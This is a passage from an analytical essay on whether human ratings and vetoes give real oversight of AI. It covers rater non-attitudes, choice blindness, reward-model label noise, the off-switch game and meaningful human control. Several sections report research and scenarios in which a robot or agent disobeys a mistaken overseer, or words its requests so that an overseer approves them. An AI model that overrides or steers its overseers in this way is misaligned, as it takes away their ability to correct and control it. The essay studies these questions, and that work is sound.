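- They judged 14 (32%) to be constructed preferences. Asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, a model declined to take sides, and one person rated this 87 and 54. It could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater was thinking about.
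- Four (9%) looked like confusion or carelessness, such as a score of 47 for a response that just repeated the question.
- One (2%) looked like a real view that the person had not yet settled.

The 57% is a share of only these 44 cases, which the researchers picked because the scores differed. The researchers do not report how many identical repeats got similar scores, so we can't infer that 57% of all ratings, or even of repeated ratings, are non-attitudes.

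The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgment. They called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a preference anyone might have about the content, so unsurprisingly they put all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and the like in that category. The other seven non-attitudes concerned factual questions. The researchers found none among responses on matters of opinion or values, where raters having no view would be most worrying.

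PRISM's design may explain some of the inconsistency. People rated the opening responses side by side, up to four at a time, so someone who used the slider to rank them might have scored the same greeting lower beside better responses than beside worse ones. Later in a conversation, they saw two responses from the same model. If these were identical, a rater who thought she had to choose between them might have moved the sliders apart arbitrarily. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds some noise to each person's ratings.

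### Are consistent raters really harsher?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent raters affect which prompts count as harmful. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

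Their detailed results are less clear. They count 17 reversed verdicts using only the consistent raters and 11 using only the inconsistent ones. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, 17 reversals would be 11% and the combined 28 would be 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two counts.

It is also doubtful that these raters were inconsistent in the relevant sense. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in random groups of that person's scores. But PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts that range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a rater who scores mild prompts lower than severe ones on the same theme looks less consistent than one who gives them all 90.

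The top of the scale could have a similar effect. Suppose a lenient rater gives 40, 60 and 80 to three prompts about violence, and 0, 10 and 20 to three about office software. A harsher rater would score each prompt 40 points higher, but the scale stops at 100, so she gives 80, 100 and 100 to the first three and 40, 50 and 60 to the rest. The researchers compared raters by their average ratio across themes. Here that average is about 0.26 for the lenient rater and 0.18 for the harsher one, which makes the harsher rater look more consistent. Without the ceiling, the two averages would be the same.

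This probably explains part of the link between consistency and harshness, because some prompts in PluriHarms scored close to the top of the scale. The prompt about winning the trust of young children averaged 85.9. Nobody has measured how much of the link it explains. Researchers could find out by having people rate identical prompts twice and checking whether those who repeat their scores are still harsher in the middle of the scale.

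### Choice blindness

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then gave people the photograph they had chosen and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

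The researchers later reversed people's survey answers about moral questions, and people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals. In other experiments, people who had defended choosing a face they had actually rejected became more likely to choose it later, and reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote. So people may form a preference partly by explaining a choice they believe they made.

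In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) gave fifty people the kind of task that raters do for RLHF. Each person read 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen response by itself and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, labeled as the person's choice. In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), the person did not object.

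In one case, a rater chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star. She picked the one that connected the name with Venus. The page then showed her the other explanation, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and she praised it as specific and accurate.

A rater who fails to notice a swap may still have had a preference, and good reasons for it, but forgotten what she read. The responses were unfamiliar, the raters had read many of them, and the page no longer showed the alternative. The reasons raters gave support this explanation. In 34.5% of the swaps, the reason fitted the response the rater had originally chosen. It fitted the swapped response in only 21%, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. Raters noticed the swap in the other 9%.

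Some people may also have noticed and said nothing, since someone doing paid work online might assume the website had made an error and carry on. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

Wu's experiment suggests that raters' explanations are poor evidence of why they chose a response, and that in at least a fifth of cases raters could find merit in the opposite choice. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, or that any are. Real RLHF pipelines don't swap labels. The software records the choice when the rater clicks, so the label is right even if the rater would accept a swap a second later.

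Memory would matter less if researchers showed raters both responses again, told them which one they had supposedly chosen, and asked whether they still agreed. A rater with a standard for judging the responses could then apply it again, even if she had forgotten her first answer.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how much wrong labels reduce a reward model's accuracy. He trained two small models on Anthropic's public set of 160,800 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random, then measured how often they picked the response that raters had preferred in a separate, unaltered set. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy dropped to about chance only when he reversed half the labels, which removes all the information in them.

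We would expect this from random errors. Suppose 90% of raters prefer one response to another. If 30% of the labels are reversed, 66% of them still favor that response (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), so the reward model still ranks it higher, but by a smaller margin. In Wu's tests, the smaller model's average margin had halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's when 33% were wrong.

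This should reassure developers, because reward models evidently recover the right order from quite unreliable ratings. But it also means that a developer who checks only accuracy would hardly notice if a fifth of the labels came from people with no opinion. Reversing a label is worse than choosing it at random, since about half of random labels are right. In these tests, reversing 10% of the labels would on average have the same effect as choosing 20% of them at random.

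The damage was much greater when Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the closest scores. He argues that this is the more realistic case, because raters are most easily swayed when two responses are close. He seems right that unreliable labels are concentrated in those pairs, but reversing all of them seems unrealistic. People with no preference between two close responses would pick each about half the time, rather than choosing the wrong one every time.

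The model trained on half-reversed labels had nothing to learn, but it still scored responses differently and tended to give longer ones higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.39). When Wu used this model to choose the best of up to 64 responses, the chosen response's score rose with the number of responses available. Scores from a model trained on the original labels did not rise.

### Do better data and better models solve the problem?

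Many comparisons are easy, and raters probably do have a preference about those. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They were fairly consistent when they had called one response "much better" but not when they had called it "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the clearer judgments. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports nearly perfect agreement among nine people who rated AI responses. The average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967, far higher than random ratings would produce.

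Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. But if developers keep only the clear cases, the reward model learns little from people about the close ones, which it will still score.

Averaging over many raters removes errors that point in different directions, such as slips, and even non-attitudes if these are close to random. But it doesn't remove influences that push most raters the same way. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back to compare four models without knowing which was which. For every extra 100 characters in an opening response, the odds that someone chose it rose by a factor of 1.57. People also gave higher ratings to conversations in which the model flattered them. Models trained on PRISM ratings were wordier and more flattering than the model they started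 from.

It is hard to say whether this is a fault in the ratings. Raters may really want more detail, and more specific responses got higher ratings even after the researchers adjusted for length. Or raters may use length as a sign of quality when they have no better criterion. More ratings of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because the average would be the same under both.

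Better statistical models can keep some of the information that a single score loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, with a wider range where ratings conflict. Zhang and colleagues also trained such models, and tested whether they could tell pairs of responses that raters disagreed about from pairs they agreed on. Given one random pair of each kind, the best models identified the disputed pair 62% of the time on one dataset and 65% on the other. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

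That is a modest improvement, but a wide range of scores still does not show why people's ratings differ. The two raters with opposite rankings would produce the same range as two people tossing coins. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a statistical model can make good use of ratings from someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts, since that is a weak preference. They object that the same model would treat a non-attitude as a weak preference too. A model could learn the difference if the data included repeated questions and recorded who answered them, but few datasets do, so the main obstacle is the data developers collect rather than the mathematics they apply to it.

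### AI feedback and written principles

Developers can also rely less on human ratings. For some tasks in mathematics and programming, software can check whether an answer is right without relying on anyone's preferences. For other tasks, developers have a language model judge the responses, often against a list of written principles. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind, *constitutional AI*, in 2022.

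AI judges' verdicts can also be unstable. Wu had 15 language models choose between responses, then told each model that it had chosen the other one. Nine of them almost always corrected him, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. Some models had apparently caught the error only by checking the explanation they had written. When Wu had the models give only their choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. When he told the models that the response they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider, they typically switched about 91% of the time. Newer models may be harder to sway, and a developer can use an AI judge without challenging its choices.

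Written principles give the judge a standard that people can read and criticise, and they may also be steadier than ratings. Kirk and colleagues showed participants in *PRISM-X* the descriptions they had written two years earlier of how an AI system should behave, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Their judgments of particular models were less consistent: after the same set of conversations, the model a person rated highest was the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. The comparison favours the written statements, though, because it is easy to agree with something general that you wrote yourself.

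People can endorse a principle without having a view on what it requires. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that Converse found non-attitudes on this kind of abstract question. They also expect people to respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", although they did not test this.

A principle such as "be helpful" also leaves open questions that raters had to decide for themselves, like whether a grieving user needs information or comfort. If the people who wrote the principle have decided, they can add a sentence saying so, and the AI judge will follow it in every judgment. Otherwise, the judge will still choose a response, but its choice will depend on its training.

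## How much is a veto worth when its holder has no settled view?

An overseer's veto is useful if she stops bad actions and lets good ones go ahead. How useful it is depends on how often she gets this right, how bad her mistakes are, and what the system would have done without her. A simple game from research on AI control combines these into one number.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only goal is to benefit a particular person, but which doesn't fully know what she wants. It is considering an action worth *u* to her, where *u* may be negative. It can act immediately, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or tell her about the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

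A person who knows *u* and makes no mistakes allows the action when *u* is positive and stops it when *u* is negative. Deferring to her therefore yields max(*u*, 0), the larger of *u* and 0. The robot doesn't know *u*, so it has to average over the possibilities, written E[ ]. Acting is worth E[*u*] and deferring is worth E[max(*u*, 0)]. Since max(*u*, 0) is never less than *u* or 0, deferring is at least as good as acting or switching off, and strictly better if the action might turn out either good or bad, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch.

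A veto is worth less if the person holding it makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it.

Let π(*u*) be the probability that the person allows an action worth *u*. The advantage of deferring, which is also what the veto is worth to her, is:

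Δ = E[π(*u*) × *u*] − max(E[*u*], 0)

This can be negative. If the robot's beliefs about *u* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*u*)] − |μ| × P(override)

The person overrides the robot when she reverses what it would have done on its best guess. The first term is the value her judgment adds, which depends on π′(*u*), the rate at which she becomes more likely to approve as the action gets better. The second term is the value that would be lost if her overrides had nothing to do with *u*. When an overseer approves actions regardless of how good they are, π′(*u*) is close to zero, so the veto is worth almost nothing or does harm.

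Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. The robot can infer her preferences from all the orders and act on those preferences instead of the latest order. Milli and colleagues prove that an optimal robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. If she does make mistakes, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying, and its long-run gain from doing so increases with the number of mistakes she makes.

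That result assumes the robot has the right model of what she might care about. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of her concerns could do worse than one that obeyed blindly, while a robot whose model added irrelevant concerns still did better. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

In the model, a mistake is a departure from preferences the person already has. If she decided every order by tossing a coin, a robot that inferred preferences from her orders would still attribute some to her. Its estimate of how much she cared about each feature would be small but almost never exactly zero, and it would choose whichever action scored highest on those estimates. It would then override her to satisfy preferences she does not have.

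### What a careless reviewer is worth

Suppose an AI agent proposes actions that each have a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 50. The table shows the average value per action with different reviewers.

| Reviewer | Average value per action |
|---|---|
| Nobody, so every action goes ahead | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| Stops every bad action and no good ones | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Approves 97% of actions, whatever they are | 0.97 × 4 = 3.88 |
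| Approves 97% of good actions and stops 13.6% of bad ones | 0.97 × 9 − 0.864 × 5 = 4.41 |

The stakes are invented. The two percentages come from Anthropic's figures for real users and for paid testers, so combining them is only an illustration.

The reviewer who decides without looking at the actions is worse than no reviewer, because she blocks some at random and the average action is worth taking. The last reviewer adds 0.41 per action, about 8% of the 5 that a perfect reviewer would add. If her time costs more than that, the firm would do better without her.

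To find when review adds value in general, let *b* again be the share of actions that are bad, and *h* and *f* the shares of bad and good actions that the reviewer refuses. Each good action gains *G* and each bad one loses *L*. Her refusals save *b* × *h* × *L* on average and give up (1 − *b*) × *f* × *G*. Leaving aside the cost of her time, review is better than letting everything through if:

*h* / *f* > (1 − *b*) × *G* / (*b* × *L*)

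In the example, the right-hand side is 9 / 5 = 1.8, so she has to be more than 1.8 times as likely to refuse a bad action as a good one. The last reviewer's ratio is about 4.5 (0.136 / 0.03). If a bad action lost only 20, the threshold would also be 4.5, and the same reviewer would add almost nothing.

A reviewer who ignores content refuses good and bad actions at the same rate, so her ratio is 1. A ratio of 1 is enough only if the agent's actions do more harm than good on average, in which case the firm should simply stop the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise point out that a verdict independent of *u* can't beat the better of acting and switching off.

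### When there is no right answer to find

All these calculations assume that *u* has a value, even if the reviewer doesn't know it. This is a fair assumption for an action like posting a firm's passwords on a public website. But if the manager has never decided whether he wants to keep the records of old customers, we can't say whether deleting them gains 10 or loses 50. We then can't calculate *h* or *f* for him, so the value of his veto on such requests is undefined rather than low.

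Suppose next that his verdict depends on how the agent words the request. He approves anything that says "remove" and refuses anything that says "permanently erase". Even if the actions do have the values in the example, the worth of his veto depends on whoever chooses the words:

- If the wording is random and each version appears half the time, he approves half of everything, which is worth 2.
- If the agent always writes "remove", he approves everything, which is worth 4. The agent has in effect made the decision.
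- If a careful developer makes "permanently erase" appear on 60% of bad actions and 10% of good ones, the review is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.4 × 5 = 6.1.

In the last case, the review adds 2.1, but a program that blocked every request containing "permanently erase" would add the same amount.

If the manager has no view of the deletion apart from his reaction to the prompt, the same deletion counts as a gain under one wording and a loss under the other. Defining *u* by his reaction, so that whatever he approves is good and whatever he refuses is bad, would make it impossible for him to be wrong. Every veto would then count as perfect, even one he decided by tossing a coin.

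His veto may still be useful in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew a person's values exactly could need an off switch, because she might know something about the world that it doesn't. The manager may know that two entries under one name belong to a father and a son, and merging them would be a mistake whatever "tidy" means. Refusing a deletion also keeps the records, so he can decide later. In the game, switching off is worth 0, which leaves out this benefit.

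*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the off-switch game to people who can't always rank the options. In one version, the person can't tell two options apart if their values are too close, so when the robot defers to her, she picks both. The paper treats this choice as a set of two outcomes and subtracts a small penalty from each for imprecision. If the robot already knows her values, deferring in such cases is always worse than deciding for her, largely because of this assumed penalty.

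In another version, the person has several competing aims, like the manager who wants both a fast database and a full history. The robot can then compare two options only if one dominates the other, for example by being at least as good on every aim and better on one. Otherwise the robot is undecided too. Benavoli and colleagues expect robots to defer more often to people like this, because several aims are harder to learn than one. But the robot would then be referring the hardest questions to somebody who may not be able to rank the options either.

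### Overseers who are still learning what they want

Some overseers don't know what an option is worth to them but can find out by trying it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models such a person as someone playing a slot machine with several arms. The payout represents how much she likes a result, such as a new way of organising her desk. Each arm has its own average payout, which she can learn only by playing. In every round, she asks for an arm, and a robot pulls either that arm or a different one. She sees the payout, but the robot sees only her requests.

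A robot that assumes she already knows what she wants could pull the arm she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this can fail permanently. Suppose she tries an unfamiliar arm once, has bad luck, and goes back to an arm she knows. From then on she requests the familiar arm and the robot pulls it, so she never discovers that the other one is better on average. Similarly, if an agent learned from the manager's first approvals to always delete records by date, he might never find out that he would prefer another rule.

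The robot can avoid this by occasionally trying every arm, whatever she requests, and doing so less often over time. In the other rounds, it pulls the arm she has requested most. As long as she most often requests the arm with the best record so far, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

The researchers also trained robots to help simulated people over 50 rounds with four arms that each paid either 1 or 0. One kind of simulated person usually requested the arm with the best record and sometimes picked one at random. A robot trained to help this kind of learner raised the total payout by 2.13. A robot trained on the assumption that she already knew the best arm lowered it by 3.95. That assumption led to lower payouts than no help for three of the four kinds of learner whose own strategies left room for improvement.

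Some people who make poor decisions alone were easy to help. Someone using the "win-stay, lose-shift" strategy requests the same arm again if it gave a reward and switches at random if it didn't. Alone, she keeps abandoning good arms after a single bad result. But the robot can tell from each request exactly whether the last result pleased her. With its help, she averaged 3.5 points less than the best arm would have given, close to the 3.2-point shortfall of the best strategy without help. So an overseer who often changes her mind may be giving the system good information, provided that she is reacting to results and not to the wording of the requests she receives.

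In this model, the robot's choices can't change how much the person likes each arm, so she only discovers preferences she already has. Real people may come to like what a system keeps showing them, as Bob does in Carroll and colleagues' example, so a robot that tried out options on them could create the preference it then satisfied. The experiments also used only simulated people, and nobody knows how closely a real overseer's requests follow any of these strategies.

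### How two reasonable approvals can add up to a loss

An overseer may have clear preferences between some options and none between others. Suppose the manager starts with a slow database that contains the full customer history (A). The agent proposes replacing it with a fast one that has no history (B). He cares about both speed and history and can't say which option is better, so he has no objection and approves. A week later, the agent proposes restoring the old database from a backup that lacks last month's sales notes (A-minus). He can't rank this against B either, so he approves again. He now has A-minus, although he prefers A and could have kept it by refusing the first proposal.

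The manager isn't indifferent between A and B, because if he valued them exactly equally, the missing notes would lead him to keep B. He has a gap in his preferences, and a small loss isn't enough to make him prefer either option. Philosophers disagree about what such gaps are.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this kind of sequence the "Single-Souring Money Pump". The manager hasn't contradicted himself, unlike the woman who lost $3 to a trader, whose choices contradicted how she valued her bets. Gustafsson points out that an exploiter could not rely on the sequence, because the victim might as well stop at B. But the manager can lose his notes without anyone trying to exploit him. If he has a 97% chance of approving each change he has no objection to, independently of the others, he will approve both of these about 94% of the time (0.97²).

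Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that people with incomplete preferences can protect themselves by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. When the manager approved B, he turned down A, so he now has to refuse A-minus. The policy never makes him act against his preferences, because he doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

In a comment on this proposal, Gustafsson argues that remembering the earlier options doesn't solve the problem, because A is no longer available by the second decision and the fact that the manager could have kept it is a sunk cost. None of his remaining options is better than A-minus, so he has no reason to rule it out. Gustafsson concludes that the gap itself is irrational. But whatever rationality requires, the policy would save the manager from a loss he cares about.

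It would also be hard for him to carry out. He has to remember every state of the database he gave up, not just the proposals he refused, and the second request describes only the change from B to A-minus. If he has approved 49 changes in a row, he has to compare the fiftieth proposal with 49 earlier states. That makes 1,225 comparisons over all 50 proposals. If a colleague approved the first change, he may not even know that A existed.

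Software could keep the record and warn him when a proposal looked like a worse version of something he once had. But it would need information on which differences he counts as losses, and his preference for A over A-minus would have to stay firm. If the agent describes the backup as "a cleaner copy", he may stop counting the missing notes as a loss.

He could follow a stricter rule and approve only changes he prefers to what he has. He would then refuse B and keep A. But suppose the agent has to move everything to the new database before it can build a better version of the full history. Under this rule, he would refuse the first step and never get the improvement.

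### Formal and real authority

People routinely approve what their subordinates propose, often with good reason. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A company's top executives can overrule its divisions, but they often rubber-stamp the divisions' projects because the divisions know more about them.

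In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and a subordinate can each investigate several projects that look the same at first. Some projects would be so bad that anyone who has learned nothing does better to choose none than to pick one at random. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *q*, and then chooses her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If she learns nothing, she relies on the subordinate, who is informed with probability *r* and proposes his own favourite. That project is worth α × *B* to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff is:

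*q* × *B* + (1 − *q*) × *r* × α × *B* − the cost of investigating

Suppose *B* is 10, *r* is 0.8 and α is 0.6. If she never investigates and approves whatever the subordinate proposes, she can expect 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 = 4.8. If she investigates enough to be informed half the time, she can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 7.4 before costs, so the effort is worthwhile if it costs less than 2.6. She has less reason to check a more reliable subordinate. With one who is always informed and whose α is 0.95, she would get 9.5 without investigating and 9.75 before costs with the same effort, so the effort would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.25.

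A veto holder also checks less if she has too many subordinates or too little time. Aghion and Tirole mention external members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished and usually have to accept it.

Approving proposals without reading them can be rational if the agent knows more than the principal, its proposals are good for her on average, and checking them would take more effort than it's worth. Some of the people who approve nearly everything in Claude Code may be in this position. Managers have another reason not to check human subordinates' work too much, because people who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. An AI agent may not react this way, so a firm has less reason to limit how much it checks the agent's work.

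An uninformed principal can still get some use out of her formal authority. If she knows that one of the projects would harm her, but not which, she can withhold approval until the subordinate gives her evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. This works only if she can verify the evidence.

A principal with no goal may approve proposals just as readily as an uninformed one, but she can't justify her trust by saying that the agent usually serves her goals. The uninformed principal has a favourite project and would recognise it if she knew the facts. The undecided principal could read every file and still have no favourite, so the model has no *B* for her. It has no α either, because nobody can measure how well an agent's proposals match an interest she hasn't formed.

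More time and better briefings would give an uninformed principal more real authority. They might help an undecided principal make up her mind, but if the agent writes the briefings, her goal may come from the agent.

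## Can a system be under human control if human reasons do not settle what it should do?

In the off-switch game, the value of a veto is how much it improves the outcome for the person holding it, so there is nothing to measure when that person doesn't count any outcome as better. Some philosophers instead define control by whether the system responds to human reasons and whether somebody understands it well enough to be responsible for what it does. This definition becomes difficult to apply when those reasons don't favour one option, even though it may seem to suit an undecided overseer, who can have reasons without having put a value on anything.

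### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many scholars and policy-makers agreed that people should keep meaningful control over such weapons, but they had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to develop one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that someone can be "in the loop" but control very little, for example if her job is to press a button whenever a light comes on.

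Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take two requirements from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza and extend them to whole systems of people and machines. In this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it was sensitive to reasons and was her own. An agoraphobic may see that she ought to help someone in the street and still be unable to go outside, so her reasons don't guide what she does. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

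*Tracking* is their version of sensitivity to reasons, and they take the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose rain stops this year's Wimbledon final and the BBC shows last year's instead. You tune in, see Roger Federer about to win, and conclude that he is this year's champion. If he does go on to win this year, your belief is true, but you would have held it even if he had lost, so you didn't know it. Similarly, a system tracks human reasons only if it would have acted differently had the relevant reasons been different. It also has to respond to the relevant facts, such as whether there are children near a target.

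A good record doesn't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and sorted new ones without a mistake. It relied on the background, which was snowy in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An agent might likewise produce a list of deletions that the manager likes without responding to anything he cares about. To find out, we would have to ask what the agent would have done if he had cared about something else.

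*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Nobody meets this condition if a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

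Meaningful control requires tracking and tracing, but not good goals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because it responds to his reasons, even though they are bad. They also leave open whose reasons count. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead of its operator's.

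### Proximal and distal reasons

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) order reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. *Proximal* reasons are simple and close to the action, like a driver's intention to brake now. *Distal* reasons are more complex and further from the action in time, like her plan to get home safely. Laws and social norms are more distal still. One action can serve several reasons at once, as when a driver steers right to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early, and do her job well the next day.

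A system can track proximal reasons but fail to track distal ones. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing the road, and the driver died. The car would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake, so it could respond to his proximal intentions. But it did not track his plan to arrive safely, because it failed to recognise the lorry and was not designed to pull over and stop when he ignored its warnings to take the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase human control, if it makes the system respond better to people's plans.

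They also point out that people usually have distal reasons without proximal ones. Someone who takes a taxi home has chosen a destination but probably has no view on which lane to use. So a person can leave details open without losing control. The manager with the customer records doesn't need an opinion on each of the agent's commands, as long as he knows what the database is for. But he has never decided what it is for, so the deletions have no plan to serve.

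When reasons conflict, a system needs some way to choose between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate this with a simple rule for a car: respond to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, John passes an accident late at night and wants to drive on, but his car pulls over because the legal duty to help is more distal than his plan to get home. They don't insist on this rule, and they say reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

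On Monday the manager wanted a fast database, and on Friday he wanted a full history. The rule doesn't rank these inconsistent wishes, because both are general plans for the same records and neither is clearly more distal.

If he has no reason either way, part of the tracking condition still applies. We can ask whether the agent would have kept the old records if he had wanted them kept for some reason, perhaps because it would have asked him or read his notes. An agent that would have found out about that reason is more under his control than one that would have deleted the records regardless. But this doesn't settle what the agent should do with the records now.

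### A career in law or as a clarinettist

The manager might find a reason if he thought harder. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, considers cases where more thought would not help. In what he calls *reasons underdetermination*, the reasons neither make one of two options better nor make them equally good.

Kozlovski takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Suppose that neither is better. It would be natural to conclude that they are equally good and toss a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an argument against this, which philosophers call the *small-improvement argument*. Let L be the legal career, C the musical career, and L+ the same legal career with a slightly higher salary:

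1. L+ is better than L.
2. If L and C were equally good, L+ would therefore be better than C.
3. But L+ is not better than C, because a small pay rise doesn't settle the choice.
4. So L and C are not equally good.

The manager faced the same kind of choice, between a fast database that kept no history and a slow one that did. That is how he lost his sales notes after giving two reasonable approvals.

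Someone could reject step 3 by saying that one career really is better but we can't tell which. There would then be a fact for a system to track, but if nobody can know it, an overseer couldn't check whether the system had tracked it.

Underdetermined reasons and unclear intentions can each occur without the other. A musician who chose the clarinet years ago may have a clear intention, even though her reasons never favoured music over law. The manager may have a decisive reason to keep customers with unpaid invoices but never have thought about them. Tracking is hardest to apply when the reasons leave a question open and the overseer hasn't settled it either.

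### Making the question precise, or making a commitment

Kozlovski discusses two ways of choosing in such cases. One, *precisification*, is for people who think the difficulty comes from vague language. "Balder" could mean having fewer hairs or having more bare scalp, and once we pick one meaning, even arbitrarily, we can say which of two men is balder. The manager could likewise decide whether "tidy" means "quick to search" or "complete".

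Ruth Chang argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that two options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She thinks the problem comes from parity rather than vagueness. In later work that Kozlovski describes, she adds that a person can commit herself to one of two such options, and that this commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits herself to music then has most reason to become a musician, which she did not have before. Chang thinks people shape their own lives through such choices.

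Either method gives a system something to track, as long as a person makes the choice. Even an arbitrary choice is enough, because the agent can follow it and would have acted differently if the person had chosen otherwise. If the agent decides what "tidy" means, its later deletions follow its own choice rather than the person's.

It is harder to say whether the manager commits himself to a criterion when he approves a list. He may have decided to judge customers by how recently they bought something, or he may have approved the list without deciding how to judge them. Also showing him the list sorted by revenue would help show which he did.

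### Do existing accounts of tracking allow for this?

Kozlovski argues that three proposals for what systems should track all overlook underdetermination. One proposal is that systems should track only the reasons people ought to act on. But those reasons often fail to settle a choice, such as the choice between law and music.

Siebert and colleagues proposed setting explicit moral limits on what a system considers. For example, designers could stop a self-driving car from judging its passenger's choice of destination, so that it would drive a gambler to a casino even if he was about to lose his child's college fund. Such limits leave the system with fewer reasons to weigh, but the remaining ones may still not favour one option.

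Finally, Kozlovski criticizes Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of proximal and distal reasons. He grants that it could settle every case if designers gave each reason a number, but objects that they would have to invent a unit of measurement that may not exist. He imagines soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages. Their commander has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation, and could reasonably respond in several ways. Software could weight each consideration and calculate the best response, but Kozlovski finds this absurd because a calculation cannot find a best response when none exists.

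Kozlovski's objection about units isn't quite fair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. They say that proximity is not an absolute value, and they use it to describe how closely a reason influences an action, not how much it matters. Their rule only needs to rank reasons by proximity, which doesn't require units. But a ranking doesn't help when two reasons are equally distal, and somebody has to choose the policy of always giving priority to the more distal reason. Kozlovski's conclusion therefore still seems right.

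A defender of tracking could answer that a system only has to stay within what the relevant reasons allow. The agent would then be under control if it kept every customer with an unpaid invoice, whatever it did with the rest. This answer is more convincing when the remaining options differ little, as when a taxi chooses between lanes. But if software recommends executing the leaders of a mutiny when negotiation would have been just as defensible, whether they live may depend on something other than human reasons, such as a quirk of the software's training data.

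### Reasons the manager ought to act on

The manager may have more reasons than he realises. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes between a *motivating reason*, which a person acts on, and a *normative reason*, a fact that counts in favour of acting whether or not she knows it. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain. If it will in fact stay dry, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

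Veluwenkamp argues that systems have to track normative reasons because the theories of responsibility behind meaningful human control concern normative reasons. For example, a drug addict's craving is a motivating reason to take the drug, but she is not in control because she can't respond to her normative reasons to stop.

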